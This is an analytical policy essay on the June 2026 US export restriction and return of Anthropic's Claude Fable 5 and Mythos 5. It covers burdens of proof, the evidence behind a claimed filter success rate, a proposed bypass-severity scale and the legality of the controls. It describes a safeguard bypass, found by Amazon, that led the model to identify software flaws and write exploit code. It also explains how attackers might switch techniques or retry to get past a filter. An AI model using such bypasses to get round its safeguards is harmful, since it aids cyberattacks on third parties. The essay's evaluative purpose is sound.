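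Written reasons determine what a refused developer can challenge, as well as what it has to fix. A court that finds the reasons inadequate usually sends the case back to the agency instead of granting the licence, and by then the developer may have a newer model. A specialist tribunal would offer a better remedy if it could quickly re-examine the evidence itself and had technical staff and access to the model.

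The public needs reasons for approvals even more than for refusals. A refused developer has the money and the motive to sue, whereas people a wrongly approved model might harm may not know they are at risk, and may be unable to show the concrete injury a court requires before hearing a case. Developers' complaints already push the regulator to approve, and the threat of lawsuits therefore adds to that pressure. Published reasons would at least let outside researchers see which doubts the official accepted and test whether they were as minor as the official thought. If the regulator withholds details that would help an attacker, the judges and any tribunal members hearing an appeal should still be able to read them.

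## The restriction and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement for frontier models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nobody had said beforehand what Anthropic would have to prove to restore Fable 5, which returned to the public nearly three weeks later.

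### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer that took part could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

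The benchmark determines only whether a model is powerful enough to review. It does not set a standard for whether the model is safe enough to release, so a developer could hand over its model, wait 30 days and still not know what would have counted as a pass. Formally, this did not matter, because the developer did not need a pass to release the model.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop an agency from imposing such a requirement if another law gives it the power, and the Commerce Department soon claimed to have that power.

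### From release to return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected partners for defensive work |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for access by any foreign national, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
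| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two products share one underlying model. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had less than 90 minutes to comply. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is right, the government reversed its position within three days.

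### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that the trouble began when Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to the paper, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

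All of these results come from Anthropic, including the account of what CAISI thought. The company had a lot of money at stake, and its account became less reassuring over time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (12 June 2026) mentioned a few minor, already known flaws, but not the exploit code. The omission may be innocent, since the company wrote the statement within hours of receiving the directive. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Their opinion deserves some weight, though it is not a test of the model.

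The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as claiming that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

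In his letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. In his letter of 30 June, he said he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to deal with security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls.

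Lutnick also posted on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to The Tribune's *US lifts export controls on Anthropics Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Approving a model, unlike lifting an export control, implies that somebody has found it acceptable, but Lutnick did not say what the finding was.

### Who had to prove what

Until 12 June, Anthropic could release Fable 5 without having to convince anyone. The directive reversed that default. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes Lutnick telling the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national used the models. The restriction stayed if Anthropic proved nothing, so the company bore the burden of persuasion.

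The government accepted almost no burden of production. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had to find what it believed was the underlying report and work out which concern to answer. A regulator's request for information would at least have identified the rule, the problem and the missing evidence.

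The safety requirement was unclear too. There are at least three candidates:

- Foreign military intelligence must not get the models.
- The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.
- The company must respond properly to a warning.

Misuse of the bypass and access by foreign governments call for different evidence. A list of approved customers could keep the models away from foreign spies, but an American criminal could still use the bypass. Even if a better filter stopped the bypass, a legitimate customer could share its access with a foreign government. The US government was worried about customers because it thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

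The order in which the models returned fits the concern about customers better than the concern about safeguards. Mythos 5 has the weaker safeguards, yet it returned first, to named institutions. Anthropic was arguing that the bypass added no risk because other models could do the same things. The government never made clear whether that argument would have been enough.

The standard of proof is even harder to identify. The export regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Neither phrase specifies how sure he had to be, and the Commerce Department had no detailed rules for AI models, comparable to the existing rules for reactors, that could have clarified them.

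It is therefore hard to say what changed the decision. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that easing officials' concerns about people bypassing the guardrails was key, which suggests that the new filter mattered. But according to press reports, Lutnick emphasised Anthropic's promises in his last letter. A promise to look for risks is not evidence that the model was safe on 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had resolved the original concerns.

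The public learned most of this from leaks. Lutnick sent his reasons to Anthropic in private letters, and Bloomberg published the first one four days later. An outside researcher could not use the letters to check whether the doubts Lutnick accepted were minor.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic's figure measures how often the new filter stops people who use the technique from Amazon's report. To judge the model's safety, an official would need to know how often the safeguards stop attackers who can choose any technique.

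Suppose ten techniques get past the old filter and all are equally easy to use. A new filter that blocks one of them 99% of the time has no effect on the other nine. It stops about 10% of attempts if attackers spread them evenly across the techniques, but almost none if attackers notice that one technique no longer works and switch to another.

An attacker can also retry a single technique until an attempt succeeds. Anthropic says the responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It does not say how many attempts it tested. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need at least 300 to show a failure rate below 1%.

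The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A filter that blocked every request about code would stop the technique 100% of the time, so an official should ask for the false alarm rate as well as the 99% figure.

Anthropic's testing from before the release is better evidence about the model in general than the 99% figure. Anthropic says its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the testers presumably either missed Amazon's technique or did not think it was worth fixing.

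### A scale for judging bypasses

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model that nobody can ever jailbreak. If so, a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would amount to a ban, and a regulator has to be able to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | A bypass scores high if |
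|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes users far beyond what existing tools offer |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little skill or effort to turn into a real attack |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find or obtain it |

Based on Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. Outsiders cannot judge the other two criteria without details that would be unwise to publish.

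The scale would have improved the argument in June, because each side could have said which score it disputed. However, capability gain measures the risk a bypass adds beyond that from freely available models, so the same bypass would score lower each year as those models improved.

The proposal also doesn't specify a score at which a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe class, but its example of that class is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A regulator would want to act well before that. The companies drafting the scale would also score weaknesses in their own products, so a government would need independent scores before relying on the scale.

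### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unknown requirements

The government also sought limits on the release of OpenAI's next model, but without a formal directive. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had previewed the model for the government and limited the release at the government's request, and quotes OpenAI's description of the limit as a "short-term step". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the administration had approved the partners for the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

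If a company has just seen a rival lose its best product, a request like this changes the default as effectively as an order. The request is also harder to challenge, because there is no order for a court to review.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, the policy analyst who opposes a licensing body, described the result as involuntary licensing. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials granting or refusing permission, knew the requirements for a licence. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. He also thought it was short of people who could write a good one, since it had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days and reportedly told the centre's staff to stop work for much of the crisis.

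Ball's essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, which suggests he may have a connection with a company the policy affected. He still accepts that the security concerns are serious. He also argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards from large-scale public use and recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale.

Ball's prediction was wrong, because Fable 5 returned on 1 July without a published standard. His complaint about the requirements still applies, and the return arguably strengthens it. Caution might be the only reason for a refusal without a standard, but the next applicant cannot learn what worked from an approval without one. OpenAI, for example, could not tell from Fable 5's return whether it needed a better filter, a list of acceptable customers or a good relationship with Lutnick.

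### The case for speed and secrecy

The government still had a reasonable case for acting fast. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to invent a fault. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks claimed, every day the model stayed online gave attackers another chance to find it, and publishing the details would have helped them. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken far too long.

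The restrictions also ended quickly. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the government's work over "just two weeks". By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about 22 months to reject Oklo's license application.

This justifies a short suspension and secrecy about the technique, but not being vague with Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguards. According to the government, officials had asked for a repair before they sent the letter, so the company may have known more than its statement suggests. Even so, the government could easily have described the fault to the company in writing. It could also have published the level of protection it wanted without telling attackers how to defeat the existing safeguards.

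The directive also did not match the danger very well. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, American criminals could have kept using the bypass. Foreign employees who might have helped fix it would have lost access, as Rozenshtein points out. The ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

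### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. It used an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

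Using Fable 5 from abroad differs from exporting a chip because the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if nobody transfers technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

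The government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to exporting it, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to build a cyberweapon. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

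Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The later *Harvard Law Review* essay calls the department's position a considerable stretch. The essay seems more persuasive about access by ordinary users, particularly given the department's own earlier opinions. Controls on the weights would be much easier to defend.

No court decided whether export controls reach AI models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future challenger would also struggle to make the government justify its decision, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to require agencies to give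 reasons. Export control is therefore a poor substitute for a licensing law, even if it does reach AI models.

### The framework after August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and did not publish the framework itself, although the framework is unclassified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

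Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but the case for keeping the procedure secret seems much weaker. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the procedure, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Their absence is odd because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

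The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models first, and that the criteria for choosing trusted partners be published. Both changes would help, but an independent assessor could confirm only that a model is powerful enough to be covered. The government would still need a separate test of whether the model's safeguards are good enough.

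Because the thresholds are classified, outsiders have little basis for judging how well the framework has worked. The White House has since put more emphasis on self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction from the June order. According to CNA, the signatories agreed on 3 December to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The committees will check promises about internal controls and audits, which do not specify how serious a bypass must be before the government asks a developer to withdraw a model.
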